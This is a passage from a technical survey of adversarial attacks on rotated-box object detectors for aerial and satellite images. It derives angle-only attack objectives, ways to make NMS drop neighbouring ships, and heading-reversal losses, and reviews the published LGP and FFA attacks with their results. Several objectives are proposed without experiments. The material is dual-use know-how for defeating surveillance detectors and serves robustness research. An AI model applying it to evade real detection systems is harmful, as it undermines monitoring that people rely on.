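A 1.5:1 box turned by 90 degrees has an IoU of exactly 0.50 with the original box, so an angle error alone can't make a less elongated object fail at mAP50. *ARS-DETR* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses an equivalent formula and puts the cutoff at the same ratio. A square fits again after a quarter turn, so it fails at mAP75 only when the error is between 25.5 and 64.5 degrees.

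An angle-only attack can therefore make a detector miss ships, bridges, harbours and large vehicles with modest angle errors. To make it miss cars, the attack has to turn their boxes by more than 47 degrees. The attack can't make the detector miss planes, storage tanks, roundabouts or baseball diamonds at mAP50, as long as their boxes are close to square. These are four of the 15 classes in DOTA-v1.0. If a detector scores 80 on each of them, angle errors alone can hardly push its mAP50 below 21, even if every other class drops to zero.

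Real detections are never perfect, and their other errors can reduce the rotation needed to make them fail. If the predicted box for the 8:1 ship is also 20% too long, the IoU is 0.83 before any rotation. The detection then fails the 0.50 threshold at 7.7 degrees and the 0.75 threshold at 1.6 degrees.

### Why mAP50 hides much of the damage

If an attack rotates the predicted boxes of all 8:1 ships by 9 degrees and those of all cars by 45 degrees, the IoUs are 0.53 and 0.52. Both are above the 0.5 threshold, so mAP50 doesn't change, but all of these boxes count as misses for mAP75.

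Ordinary angle errors are hard to see in mAP50. Zeng and colleagues compared rotated-box detectors on clean images and found that, on DOTA, S2A-Net led a rotated ATSS detector by 1.9 points at mAP50 but trailed it by 4.9 at mAP75. On DIOR-R, it led by 1.0 point at mAP50 and trailed by 4.4 at mAP75. They recommend mAP75 for judging precise detectors, and the same reasoning applies to attacks on the angle.

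Still, mAP75 does not isolate angle errors, because errors in position and size lower it too. Measuring the angle error directly would be better, but the result depends on how predictions are matched to objects. Matching at an IoU of 0.50 excludes any correctly centred and sized box on an 8:1 ship whose angle is off by more than 9.6 degrees, so a successful attack could appear to cause only small errors. Matching by the distance between centres keeps these boxes in the average.

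### Choosing what to maximise

An angle-only attack can use PGD as it stands and replace the training loss with an objective *J* that depends only on the angle:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\sum_{i\in M}J\left(\theta_i(x+\delta),\,\theta_i^{\,t}\right)$$

Here *M* is the set of predicted boxes that the attacker wants to turn, *θᵢ* is the predicted angle and *θᵢᵗ* is the true angle. *M* should include every high-scoring candidate near an object. If the attacker turns only the best box, NMS may keep a neighbouring candidate with the right angle instead. An attacker who wants the ship to be detected with a false orientation can add a penalty for lowering its confidence score. The objectives that follow are derived by analysing the encodings and have no experimental results to support them.

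The obvious choice for *J* is the raw difference between the two angle values. It works for small turns but not for large ones. Take a car whose true angle is 80 degrees under the le90 convention, and let the attack lower the predicted angle step by step:

| Predicted angle | Raw difference | Real difference | sin² of the difference | IoU for a 2:1 car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78° | 2° | 2° | 0.00 | 0.96 |
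| 35° | 45° | 45° | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| -10° | 90° | 90° | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| -55° | 135° | 45° | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| -90° | 170° | 10° | 0.03 | 0.83 |

The raw difference keeps rising after the box has turned more than 90 degrees from the true orientation, although the real error is then falling. At the maximum raw difference, 90 + |*θᵗ*| degrees, the real error is only 90 - |*θᵗ*|. For a car at 89 degrees, the raw difference is therefore largest when the box is only 1 degree off. The attack also wastes steps on predictions that start on the wrong side of the boundary, as the previous section showed. A weak attack on a ship whose angle is well inside the range has neither problem, since it needs to turn the box only about 10 degrees.

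A periodic objective removes the boundary:

$$J=\sin^2(\theta-\theta^t),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}=\sin 2(\theta-\theta^t)$$

This loss peaks at a real error of 90 degrees and gives a box at -90 degrees the same value as one at 90. It has two weaknesses. Its gradient is zero when the prediction is exactly right, so the attack needs a random start or a target angle, such as 60 degrees from the truth. Also, a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so the attack rotates a square box past its worst position at 45 degrees and back to a perfect fit.

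Minimising the rotated IoU, with the centre and size held fixed, handles both cases. For a small error *d* in radians and an aspect ratio *r*,

$$\mathrm{IoU}\approx 1-\frac{d}{2}\left(r+\frac1r\right).$$

The slope of the IoU objective doesn't vanish as the angle error approaches zero. A one-degree error lowers the IoU of an 8:1 ship by 0.071 and that of a square by only 0.017, so when an image contains several objects, the attack concentrates on the ones it can make the detector miss. The objective also has no angular boundary, because it depends on where the boxes lie rather than on the convention for numbering their angles. However, it requires a differentiable calculation of the intersection of two rotated boxes, which takes more work than computing a sine. An attacker can also stop attacking a box once its IoU is safely below 0.50 and use the rest of the perturbation on other objects.

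### Objectives for each encoding

The encoding determines which outputs the attacker has to move.

| Encoding | Outputs under attack | Angle-only objective |
|---|---|---|
| Plain angle | one number | maximise sin² of the error, or minimise rotated IoU |
| CSL | a score for each angle bin | raise a distant bin's score above those near the true angle |
| PSC, FSC | cosines, or cosines and sines | move the code towards that of a wrong angle |
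| Corner or midpoint offsets | offsets and the enclosing box | move the corners towards those of a turned box |
| Gaussian loss, angle output | one number | maximise the KLD with centre and size fixed |
| GauCho | three matrix entries | maximise sin² of the decoded angle |

With CSL, raising the classification loss isn't enough, because the top score may simply move to the next bin and turn the box by 1 degree. The attacker should choose a target bin *k*\* and maximise

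$$J=z_{k^*}-\max_{k\in K}z_k,$$

where the *z* are the bin scores and *K* contains the bins close to the true angle. If the target bin also outscores the remaining bins once *J* is positive, the box jumps to the target angle. With the default 6-degree radius, training sets the target value of a bin 10 degrees from the truth at 0.25, and that of a bin 20 degrees away at 0.004. A long ship should therefore be easier to turn far enough than a car, which needs a bin more than 47 degrees away.

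Zeng and colleagues' version of CSL derives the smoothing from the rotated IoU at each angle error, so the targets fall off quickly for a ship and stay high at every angle for a square. An attacker should therefore find a nearly square box easy to turn, but turning it barely lowers its IoU.

The two-frequency phase coder, PSCD, takes the precise angle from its fine code and uses its coarse code to choose between two answers 90 degrees apart, so the final angle always stays within 45 degrees of the coarse one. An attacker can make the detector miss the 8:1 ship by shifting the fine phase by about 39 degrees, which turns the box by 9.6 degrees. For the 2:1 car, even the largest turn that the fine code allows leaves an IoU of 0.52, so the attacker has to corrupt the coarse code to make the detector miss it.

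If the first stage encodes boxes with midpoint offsets, an attack on it can't change the angle alone, because turning a box also changes the horizontal box around it. When an 8:1 ship turns from 45 to 35 degrees, its enclosing box becomes 12% wider and 15% shorter. The attacker has to change the enclosing box's width and height together with the midpoint offsets, or attack the angle in the second stage.

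The first stage may still be worth attacking, because an angle error there could weaken the class score in the second stage. The second stage takes its features from inside the tilted candidate box, and a box that is 10 degrees off has only 65% of its area on the 8:1 ship. The rest covers water or the neighbouring ship.

GauCho's unstable angle on nearly square boxes matters to someone who needs an aircraft's orientation, but hardly at all to mAP50.

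An attack that only raises a detector's training loss weights the angle as that loss does, and recent detectors differ in this weighting. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), YOLOv8 and YOLO11 train their angle branch through ProbIoU, an overlap measure between Gaussians, whereas YOLO26 adds a separate angle loss that takes the aspect ratio into account. The same attack could therefore affect the predicted angle quite differently in two generations of one detector family, so a comparison of their robustness should also include an attack with an explicit angle objective.

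### Published attacks on box geometry

No published attack on an aerial detector appears to explicitly target the predicted angle. The closest attacks target the position or shape of horizontal boxes.

The attack in *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) pushes boxes away from where the detector first placed them. It changes pixels in selected parts of each object by at most 10, over 10 steps, rather than adding a conspicuous printed patch as the title might suggest. The changes affect about 6% of the pixels in the paper's DIOR images.

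Their starting point was an older loss that drives every box towards enormous coordinates so that it covers the whole image. An attack confined to small regions can't achieve that, so this loss never gets close to its goal and its large gradients drown out those of the classification loss. Their replacement, the box-drifting loss, is bounded:

$$L_{BDL}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\ \mathrm{IoU}\left(B_i(x),\,B_j(\hat x)\right)$$

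*Bᵢ*(*x*) is one of the *N* boxes detected in the clean image, and *Bⱼ*(*x̂*) runs over the boxes in the attacked image. The attack minimises this loss together with the detector's class probabilities. Once no box in the attacked image overlaps *Bᵢ*(*x*), the gradient for that object becomes zero.

The ablation on a 2,000-image sample of DIOR separates the contributions. All of these detectors use horizontal boxes:

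| Detector (2023 tests) | Clean mAP | Class loss only | With the coordinate loss | With the box-drifting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 88.3 | 55.2 | 50.9 | 47.8 |
| FCOS | 87.3 | 55.8 | 52.6 | 47.0 |
| RetinaNet | 87.3 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 39.6 |

Attacking the class scores lowers performance by 31 to 44 points, and adding the box-drifting loss lowers it by another 3 to 9. Sun and colleagues didn't test the box-drifting loss without the class loss, so the table doesn't show the effect of attacking geometry alone. They also attacked detectors on DOTA, again with horizontal boxes.

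Their loss would work for rotated boxes if rotated IoU replaced ordinary IoU. In an angle-only version, however, the two boxes would share a centre and always overlap, so the IoU could never reach zero, the loss's natural stopping point. The minimum IoU for a 2:1 car is 0.33, which is another reason to stop at a chosen IoU instead.

*An adversarial example attack method based on predicted bounding box adaptive deformation* (Dai, 2024) attacks the aspect ratio of predicted boxes. Its added loss stretches a box's longer side and shrinks its shorter one, so that the shape departs from that of the true box. The attack targets YOLOv4 and YOLOv5 with horizontal boxes. It perturbs the whole image in 10 steps, changing each pixel by at most 6.

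On the NWPU VHR-10 dataset of aerial images, YOLOv4 scores 89.5 on clean images. PGD lowers the score to 4.5 without the deformation loss and to 2.2 with it. For an iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, adding the loss lowers the score from 3.1 to 0.8. On DIOR, adding it lowers scores by a further 0.5 to 2.3 points or so. The deformation loss thus strengthens attacks whose other losses already break the detector, and these results give little evidence of what an attack on shape alone could do.

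Even these gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Dai tried weights for the deformation loss from 0 to 9.9 in steps of 0.1, reported the best one, and also used the test images for validation. In one setting, only weights between 1.7 and 3.3 gave better results than omitting the loss.

With PGD, the deformation loss made the attack weaker, raising average precision from 0.3 to 8.8 on vehicles and from 0.4 to 3.3 on storage tanks. Both classes often stand in tight groups. According to Dai, a stretched box can reach a neighbour's true box and count as a detection of that neighbour. Turning a box about its own centre shouldn't cause this as much. If a car's box turns by 90 degrees next to a parallel car that touches its long side, its IoU with the neighbour's box is only 0.14.

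Results from street scenes give further reason to doubt that attacking geometry alone works well. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) compared several objectives for a patch computed on YOLOv3 and tested on other detectors. Using IoU alone brought no benefit, but combining it with the class or object score did. But the IoU-only version picked its boxes at random, so poor box selection may explain part of the failure.

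Two papers on aerial detectors involve box shape or direction, but neither attacks the predicted angle. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu et al., 2023) attacks rotated-box detectors with a shape loss that rescales width and height but leaves the angle unchanged. The direction in *DGA* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2024) is that of the adversarial patch relative to the camera.

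### Orientation attacks in neighbouring fields

Two attacks on other kinds of detectors also don't isolate errors in orientation. Text detectors can predict angles, as *EAST* (2017) does when it finds text in photographs by predicting an angle map and rotated rectangles. But *Universal Defensive Underpainting Patch* (2023), an attack on text reading, tries to make the text invisible to the software, not to turn its box. For ships in radar images, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026) evaluates its patch on YOLOv5 and YOLOv11 by mAP50 and by mAP averaged over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

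The most relevant evidence comes from self-driving cars, where detectors use laser (LiDAR) scans to fit a three-dimensional box to each object, including its yaw, the angle it faces on the road. In *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks on four such detectors and measured errors in size, position and yaw separately for objects that were still detected. On the nuScenes driving dataset, yaw was disproportionately sensitive, although none of the attacks specifically targeted it.

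Three of the five attacks minimise a combination of class probability and IoU, much like a rotated version of the box-drifting loss. One of these deletes points from the laser scan. Against FocalFormer3D, a recent detector, it cut average precision on cars by 21% and confidence by only 2.5%, yet many of the remaining boxes pointed in badly wrong directions, so the angle can evidently be wrong even when the class confidence barely changes. An attack on internal features had nearly the opposite effect on two detectors. Their average precision fell sharply, but their boxes were fairly accurate on the objects they still found.

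It is uncertain how far this carries over to aerial images. Deleting laser points removes the geometry from which the detector infers yaw, while a pixel perturbation leaves a ship's outline visible. The scoring also differs, because the nuScenes benchmark matches boxes by the distance between their centres. A yaw error therefore does not lower average precision there, but it does lower rotated IoU, at least for long objects.

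Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024) come closest to deliberately choosing a false heading in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*. They place pieces of cardboard around a parked car to distort the box that an approaching self-driving car assigns to it. They first use PGD to search for changes in the parked car's perceived state that would make it seem about to drive into the approaching car's path. They then look for cardboard positions that produce those changes. The perceived state includes position and motion as well as heading, so the attack doesn't target the angle alone.

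Other 3D attacks are less specific to the angle. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) includes location, velocity and class among the possible targets. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) includes an orientation angle in its box parameters, but its attack raises the overall prediction error.

A fairly simple experiment would settle whether an aerial detector's predicted angle is easier to attack than its scores. On one trained detector, an experimenter would record for each object the smallest epsilon at which an angle-only attack lowers the IoU below 0.50, and the smallest epsilon at which an attack on the scores makes the detection disappear.

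### Effects on duplicate removal

Angle errors can also cause missed detections through NMS, and smaller errors may be enough to do so. Two ships with 8:1 aspect ratios, moored hull to hull, have true boxes that touch but don't overlap. If the attack rotates one predicted box by about 10.6 degrees, the IoU between the two predicted boxes exceeds 0.1, the NMS threshold in Oriented R-CNN, and NMS deletes the lower-scoring box.

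Turning the two boxes 5.3 degrees each in opposite directions is enough to make NMS discard one of them, even though each would still have an IoU of 0.69 with its own ship and count as correct at mAP50. In a crowded harbour, an attacker can therefore make the detector miss a ship with roughly half the angle error required in the table above. Turning both boxes the same way doesn't work, because they stay nearly parallel and hardly overlap. An objective for this attack would maximise the rotated IoU between neighbouring predictions, without using the true angles.

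The opposite failure, in which NMS leaves several boxes on one object, is harder to cause. Two boxes with the same centre and an aspect ratio of *r*, turned by *d* relative to each other, have an IoU of 1/(2*r* sin *d* - 1) once *d* is large. To get below an NMS threshold of 0.1, the 8:1 ship needs candidates that differ by more than 43 degrees. For aspect ratios below 5.5, no angle brings the IoU under 0.1. With a looser threshold of 0.3, the ship's candidates need to differ by only about 16 degrees.

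Attackers can also exploit rules that compare angles directly. For a ship three times as long as it is wide, the rule in the 2018 ship detector described earlier would discard a prediction whenever two candidates with the same centre differ in angle by more than 15 but less than about 46 degrees.

### Uses that need the heading

Some tasks depend on the angle itself, and Zeng and colleagues mention heading estimation and the recognition of specific types of object. A ship's box turned by 9 degrees still counts as correct at mAP50, but a course projected 10 kilometres ahead from that angle ends about 1.6 kilometres to one side of the true course. A car's box can point across the road and still count as correct at mAP50.

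A heading also distinguishes front from back. *FGSD* (2020), a dataset of ships in satellite images, stores the heading as a vector from the ship's centre to its bow. HRSC2016 marks the tip of the bow instead. A detector that predicts heading needs an extra output, which an attacker can also target.

Reversing that output leaves the box exactly where it was. The rotated IoU doesn't change, so neither mAP50 nor mAP75 registers the attack, and the sin² objective above can't produce it because it treats a half turn as no error. The attacker needs an objective that repeats only after a full turn, such as

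$$J=\tfrac12\left[1-\cos(\psi-\psi^t)\right],$$

where *ψ* is the predicted heading and *ψᵗ* the true one. It is largest when the bow and stern have changed places. If the detector chooses between the two ends with a yes-or-no output, the attacker has to change only that one decision, and the ship appears to be leaving port when it is arriving.

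## Attacks that perturb the whole image

An attacker who has the image file can change any of its pixels by a small amount. The two main attacks of this kind on rotated-box detectors date from 2023 and 2024. Neither explicitly targets the box's angle, yet both remove most of the correct detections.

### How LGP works

LGP, a white-box attack that Li and colleagues published in 2023, is designed to make the detector treat every object as background. It starts from the detector's candidate boxes before NMS, which can number in the thousands. Some objects have far more candidates than others, so an attack on all of them tends to neglect the objects with few. For each object, LGP instead uses the clean image to select the five candidates that overlap the true box most and the five with the highest class scores. The second group includes confident candidates that fit the object poorly, for example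 because another object covers part of it.

The candidate boxes move as the image changes, and a box that the attack ignored can replace one that it suppressed. After every step, LGP searches the new candidates for the best match to each original target, by overlap and score, and attacks those matches next. The search needs only the detector's outputs, so it works on one-stage, two-stage and transformer detectors. LGP also uses the true boxes, but an attacker without them can use the detector's predictions on the clean image instead. On S2A-Net, this substitution made the attack slightly stronger, reducing mAP50 to 4.3 instead of 5.2.

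Three losses act on the targets. The shape loss gives each box a wrong size to move towards:

$$L_{shape}=\ell(w-w')+\ell(h-h'),\qquad w'=\zeta w,\quad h'=\zeta h,\quad \theta'=\theta$$

Here *ℓ* is the Smooth L1 penalty, and *ζ* is 3 on DOTA, so the goal is a box three times as long and wide. LGP recomputes this goal at every step and keeps the predicted angle, so the shape loss changes only width and height.

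Enlarging a box works on objects of every shape. If both sides grow by a factor *s* around the same centre, the IoU with the true box falls to 1/*s*², so growing each side by 42% is enough to make a detection fail at mAP50. This applies to storage tanks as well as ships, whereas an angle error can't make a storage tank detection fail at that threshold.

The location loss lowers the overlap with the true box *bᵗ* and pushes the centre *o* away from the true centre *oᵗ*:

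$$L_{loc}=\mathrm{IoU}(b,b^t)-\ell(o-o^t)$$

This loss could affect the angle indirectly, since turning a long box lowers its rotated IoU. Li and colleagues report no angle errors, so it is unclear how far the boxes turn.

The class loss raises the score *z* of the background class. For detectors that have no background output, LGP uses cross-entropy instead. With the default weights, the total for *N* targets is

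$$L=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(L_{shape}+L_{loc}\right)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}L_{cls},\qquad L_{cls}=-z_{background}.$$

The two geometry losses are averages and the class loss is a sum, so the class loss gains weight as the number of targets grows.

LGP has no fixed perturbation budget. It adds a penalty for changing the image, and the penalty is smaller near the objects. Inside a region 1.5 times the size of an object's box, the weight at a pixel is proportional to

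$$H(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{(x-x_c)^2+(y-y_c)^2}{w^2+h^2}},$$

where (*x_c*, *y_c*) is the centre of the object. Outside these regions *H* is 1. It is 0 at the centre of an object and 0.5 at the corners of its box, so the changes gather on the objects without a hard border. Once the detector takes an object for background, LGP drops that object from the set it is attacking. The attack stops when the set is empty or after 50 steps.

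### Results on eight detectors

Li and colleagues attacked eight rotated-box detectors with the same settings on the DOTA-v1.0 validation images. The last column below is calculated from their counts of predicted boxes that reach an IoU of 0.75 with a true box.

| Detector (2023 tests, rotated boxes) | Type | Clean mAP50 | mAP50 under LGP | Precise boxes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oriented R-CNN | two-stage | 83.3 | 4.0 | 10% |
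| Gliding Vertex | two-stage | 81.3 | 23.1 | 37% |
| RoI Transformer | two-stage | 86.5 | 20.8 | 31% |
| ReDet | two-stage | 83.3 | 22.0 | 33% |
| Rotated RetinaNet | one-stage | 74.7 | 10.2 | 10% |
| Rotated FCOS | one-stage | 78.7 | 4.9 | 8% |
| S2A-Net | one-stage | 81.2 | 5.2 | 9% |
| AO2-DETR | transformer | 85.0 | 8.6 | 26% |

Every detector loses at least 70% of its mAP50. AO2-DETR, a DETR-family detector that predicts rotated boxes, keeps 26% of its precise boxes but only 10% of its mAP50. Many of its boxes probably still fit their objects but have the wrong class or confidence scores that are too low.

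The clean scores are higher than those on DOTA's test set, where Oriented R-CNN scores about 75.7. Researchers often train DOTA detectors on the training and validation images together, so the training data for some of these models may have included the attacked images.

Gliding Vertex, RoI Transformer and ReDet score highest under the default attack, each keeping an mAP50 above 20. All three start with horizontal regions and produce oriented boxes later, whereas Oriented R-CNN proposes oriented boxes from the start. These scores don't show that the first design is more robust, because much of RoI Transformer's apparent robustness came from candidates that the default attack did not target. When Li and colleagues raised the number of overlap-based targets per object from 5 to 25, RoI Transformer's mAP50 fell from 20.8 to 16.0, and with 50 targets it fell to 9.0.

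The eight detectors also encode the angle differently, but they differ in so much else that the table can't show whether the encoding matters.

The results also don't suggest that rotated boxes are especially fragile. Li and colleagues attacked eight horizontal-box detectors on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs. These detectors kept 2% to 22% of their clean mAP50, while the rotated-box detectors kept 5% to 28%. The comparison is rough because the images, classes and attack settings all differ.

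### How LGP compares with PGD

Li and colleagues also ran PGD against Oriented R-CNN, once targeting its class scores and once targeting its box offsets. PSNR-B measures how close the attacked image is to the original, and higher values mean a less visible change.

| Attack on Oriented R-CNN (rotated boxes) | Epsilon | PSNR-B | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 83.3 |
| PGD on the box offsets | 1 | 47.6 | 50.7 |
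| PGD on the box offsets | 2 | 43.9 | 30.3 |
| PGD on the box offsets | 4 | 38.5 | 15.1 |
| PGD on the box offsets | 8 | 35.2 | 10.0 |
| PGD on the class scores | 8 | 36.1 | 14.3 |
| DAG | 8 | 45.2 | 4.5 |
| LGP, 50 steps | no fixed limit | 47.3 | 4.0 |

Li and colleagues found that at epsilon 8, attacking only the boxes does more damage than attacking only the classes. This shows that an attack on box geometry alone can break a rotated-box detector. Sun and colleagues didn't test such an attack on horizontal boxes, since their tests always included a class loss. Li and colleagues don't separate angle from position and size, so their result doesn't show how much the angle contributes.

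Small budgets are more informative on this point because they leave more accuracy to lose. A change of at most 1 in each pixel value already lowers Oriented R-CNN's accuracy by 33 points, but an extra angle objective could still make a visible difference at that budget. It could hardly do so against an attack that leaves only 4.0. Li and colleagues report the class attack only at epsilon 8, so it isn't known whether the class scores or the boxes fail first as the budget grows.

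PGD also fails to find the worst case, since LGP and DAG, a 2017 attack that pushes candidates towards wrong classes, both lower mAP50 further with far less visible changes. A defence that withstands this version of PGD could therefore still fail against either of them. LGP lowers mAP50 by only half a point more than DAG, but it takes about 6 seconds per image, compared with 24 for DAG.

LGP and PGD at epsilon 1 have almost the same PSNR-B, but this comparison makes LGP look somewhat better than it is. PSNR-B averages over the whole image, and a value of 47.3 corresponds to a typical change of about 1.1 per pixel. If nearly all of the change fell on a tenth of the image, the typical change there would be about 3.5. PGD at epsilon 1 can't produce changes that large, because it can't change any pixel by more than 1.

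A good part of the effect of both attacks comes from pixels outside the boxes, especially with PGD. When Li and colleagues kept only the changes on the objects, Oriented R-CNN's score recovered from 10.0 to 54.4 under the PGD box attack and from 4.0 to 19.0 under LGP.

### Which losses do the damage

The ablation on Oriented R-CNN adds LGP's parts one at a time. The first three rows use a penalty on image change that doesn't treat objects differently from the rest of the image. FID also measures how much the images change, and a lower FID means less change.

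| Version of LGP | FID | mAP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Class loss | 0.104 | 21.6 |
| Class and shape losses | 0.183 | 10.9 |
| Class, shape and location losses | 0.184 | 10.5 |
| All losses, lighter penalty near objects | 0.195 | 5.7 |
| Full LGP, which also drops hidden objects | 0.268 | 4.0 |

Adding the shape loss halves the detection accuracy that remains under the class loss alone, while the location loss adds almost nothing. However, the shape loss also increases the perturbation, raising FID by three-quarters. The attack has no fixed budget, so each added loss term gives it more weight relative to the penalty on image change. Some of the 10.7-point gain therefore probably comes from changing the image more. A comparison at equal epsilon would separate the effect of the loss from that of the larger perturbation.

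LGP's choice of targets also matters. The full attack weakens from 4.0 to 5.7 if it targets all the candidates before NMS instead, and to 9.8 if it targets only the final detections.

### FFA attacks the features

LGP works on a detector's outputs, which differ between designs. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) instead attack the features with foreground feature approximation (*FFA*). Its premise is that detectors with different heads often share the same kind of backbone, so a perturbation that corrupts the backbone's features should transfer between them.

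The preprint of *FFA* describes the steps. The attacker runs the detector on the clean image and keeps the boxes with scores above 0.75. Next, the attacker superimposes ten training images to make a hybrid image in which no object is recognisable. The backbone extracts early-layer features from each object's region and from the same region of the hybrid image. The attack then changes the object's pixels until the two sets of features are similar, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them as the main loss:

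$$L=L_{feat}+0.1\,L_{pre}+0.1\,L_{per}$$

*L_pre* has a class term that favours background and a box term based on the distance between predicted and true centres, but no angle term. *L_per* penalises the change to the image. The attack takes 50 steps and, unlike PGD, changes only pixels on the objects.

On Oriented R-CNN, the feature loss alone lowers mAP50 to 11.2. Adding the prediction loss lowers it to 8.9, and adding the penalty on image change lowers it to 3.3. The penalty's effect is surprising, because constraining the attack should weaken it. mAP50 is 34.2, 6.7, 4.1 and 3.3 after 1, 10, 20 and 50 optimisation steps, but it unexpectedly rises to 6.8 after 100. The optimisation evidently isn't very stable, and the attack could probably lower mAP50 below 3.3.

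Zhu and colleagues use only shallow features. According to the journal's public review record for *FFA*, a reviewer asked why. The published ablation does not answer the question, because it compares losses but not layers.

FFA can also make a detector mistake one class for another. The attacker swaps the hybrid image for a picture of the desired class and changes the class term to match. On UCAS-AOD, Zhu and colleagues made detectors label planes as athletics grounds. Oriented R-CNN's score on planes fell from 90.1 to 18.7, yet it produced 2,876 boxes of the false class at an IoU of 0.75, compared with 3,505 plane boxes on the clean images. Most of the boxes thus stayed close to the planes while their class changed. An angle-only attack has the reverse effect, so class and geometry can fail separately.

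### Transfer between seven detectors

The main table in the journal version of *FFA* covers seven rotated-box detectors on 1,500 DOTA tiles. Each row below lists the surrogate, which is the detector the attacker used to compute the perturbation, and each column lists the detector under test. All values are mAP50.

| Surrogate | Oriented R-CNN | Gliding Vertex | RoI Transformer | ReDet | S2A-Net | Rotated RetinaNet | Rotated FCOS |
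|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.1 | 80.9 | 87.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 77.6 |
| Oriented R-CNN | 3.3 | 14.2 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 20.5 | 19.1 | 19.8 |
| Gliding Vertex | 27.2 | 21.6 | 30.5 | 52.8 | 29.5 | 25.7 | 30.6 |
| RoI Transformer | 31.9 | 26.2 | 18.0 | 55.0 | 28.6 | 27.5 | 29.6 |
| ReDet | 50.2 | 50.6 | 53.0 | 19.6 | 53.4 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| S2A-Net | 39.3 | 38.9 | 47.8 | 55.4 | 4.5 | 43.6 | 48.2 |
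| Rotated RetinaNet | 49.3 | 47.1 | 45.8 | 44.9 | 51.0 | 8.5 | 41.5 |
| Rotated FCOS | 35.1 | 40.5 | 38.6 | 41.7 | 38.2 | 46.3 | 9.2 |

Oriented R-CNN is the best surrogate. Its perturbations leave the other six detectors at 20.5 on average, compared with 33 for the next best, Gliding Vertex, and 54 for ReDet.

Gliding Vertex falls to 14.2 under the perturbation from Oriented R-CNN, but only to 21.6 under the one made with its own gradients. With LGP, the corresponding figures are 19.3 and 23.1. A white-box attack should be at least as strong as a transfer attack, so the white-box attacks on Gliding Vertex must be failing to find the strongest perturbations. Its good result in the LGP table, like RoI Transformer's, is therefore at least partly due to a weak attack.

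FFA transfers better than LGP in nearly every pairing. When the perturbations are computed on Oriented R-CNN, the other detectors score an average of 23.2 under LGP and 20.5 under FFA. But FFA's perturbations are also more visible, and Li and colleagues found that more visible perturbations tend to transfer better, so the feature loss may not be the only reason for FFA's advantage.

The white-box comparison between the two attacks is less reliable. Five of the seven white-box scores for LGP in *FFA* are identical to those of Li and colleagues, even though the two papers' clean scores differ (by 4.2 points for Rotated RetinaNet). Zhu and colleagues probably took these five from the earlier paper. FFA's lead in the white-box tests is at most 2.8 points, so a different selection of images could explain it.

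Li and colleagues ran their own transfer tests, which included the transformer detector AO2-DETR. Perturbations computed on Oriented R-CNN left S2A-Net at 24.7 and AO2-DETR at 32.3. Perturbations computed on AO2-DETR left Oriented R-CNN at 51.5 and S2A-Net at 49.5. AO2-DETR is thus a poor surrogate and a fairly hard target, much like ReDet.

### Does rotation equivariance protect ReDet?

In the transfer table, ReDet still scores 30.2 under the perturbation from Oriented R-CNN, ten points above any other detector. According to *Measuring the Impact of Rotation Equivariance on Aerial Object Detection* (2025), ReDet was the first aerial detector with a rotation-equivariant network. In such a network, the features rotate predictably when the image rotates, whereas an ordinary convolutional network has to learn each orientation separately. ReDet then aligns the features with each box's direction,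 so a ship gives nearly the same features at any heading.

This design might make ReDet harder to fool, or perturbations made for ordinary networks might miss ReDet's weak points because it differs from the surrogates.

The white-box results favour the second explanation. RoI Transformer is the best control because ReDet builds on it. When each detector is attacked using its own gradients, FFA lowers ReDet to 19.6 and RoI Transformer to 18.0, and LGP lowers them to 22.0 and 20.8. ReDet keeps about 3 percentage points more of its clean score than RoI Transformer does under either attack, compared with more than 14 under the perturbation from Oriented R-CNN.

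Even ReDet's small white-box advantage may not be real. Its score of 22.0 and RoI Transformer's 20.8 both come from the same attack with the default number of targets per object. Using more targets cut RoI Transformer's score to 9.0. Li and colleagues didn't report ReDet's score with more targets, but a similar drop seems likely.

ReDet is also the worst surrogate in the table. A difference in features explains both why other detectors' perturbations have little effect on ReDet and why ReDet's perturbations have little effect on them, whereas greater robustness would explain only the former. The backbone is an obvious candidate for the source of this difference, because ReDet normally uses a rotation-equivariant version of ResNet50, while the other six detectors use the standard one. However, AO2-DETR is also a poor surrogate and a hard target, and it is not rotation-equivariant.

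ReDet doesn't consistently resist transferred attacks, either. With Rotated RetinaNet as the surrogate, ReDet falls to 44.9, slightly below RoI Transformer and Oriented R-CNN. When Zhu and colleagues used perturbations from Oriented R-CNN to turn planes into basketball courts on UCAS-AOD, ReDet's score on planes fell to 42.6, RoI Transformer's to 43.2 and Gliding Vertex's to 45.8. These results count against a general protective effect, but they don't fit the second explanation well, since a mismatch with the surrogate should have helped ReDet here too.

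The best evidence for a protective effect comes from tests with natural corruption. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduces two benchmarks. DOTA-C applies 19 types of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to DOTA's test images, each at five levels of severity, and DOTA-Cloudy adds clouds from real satellite images. He, Ding and colleagues trained eleven rotated-box detectors on clean images only. The table shows mAP50 for ReDet and its control.

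| Detector (2023 tests, rotated boxes) | Clean | DOTA-C | Share kept | DOTA-Cloudy | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoI Transformer, ResNet50 | 76.1 | 39.9 | 52% | 60.0 | 79% |
| ReDet | 76.7 | 45.9 | 60% | 66.2 | 86% |
| RoI Transformer, ConvNeXt-T | 75.0 | 47.8 | 64% | 64.5 | 86% |

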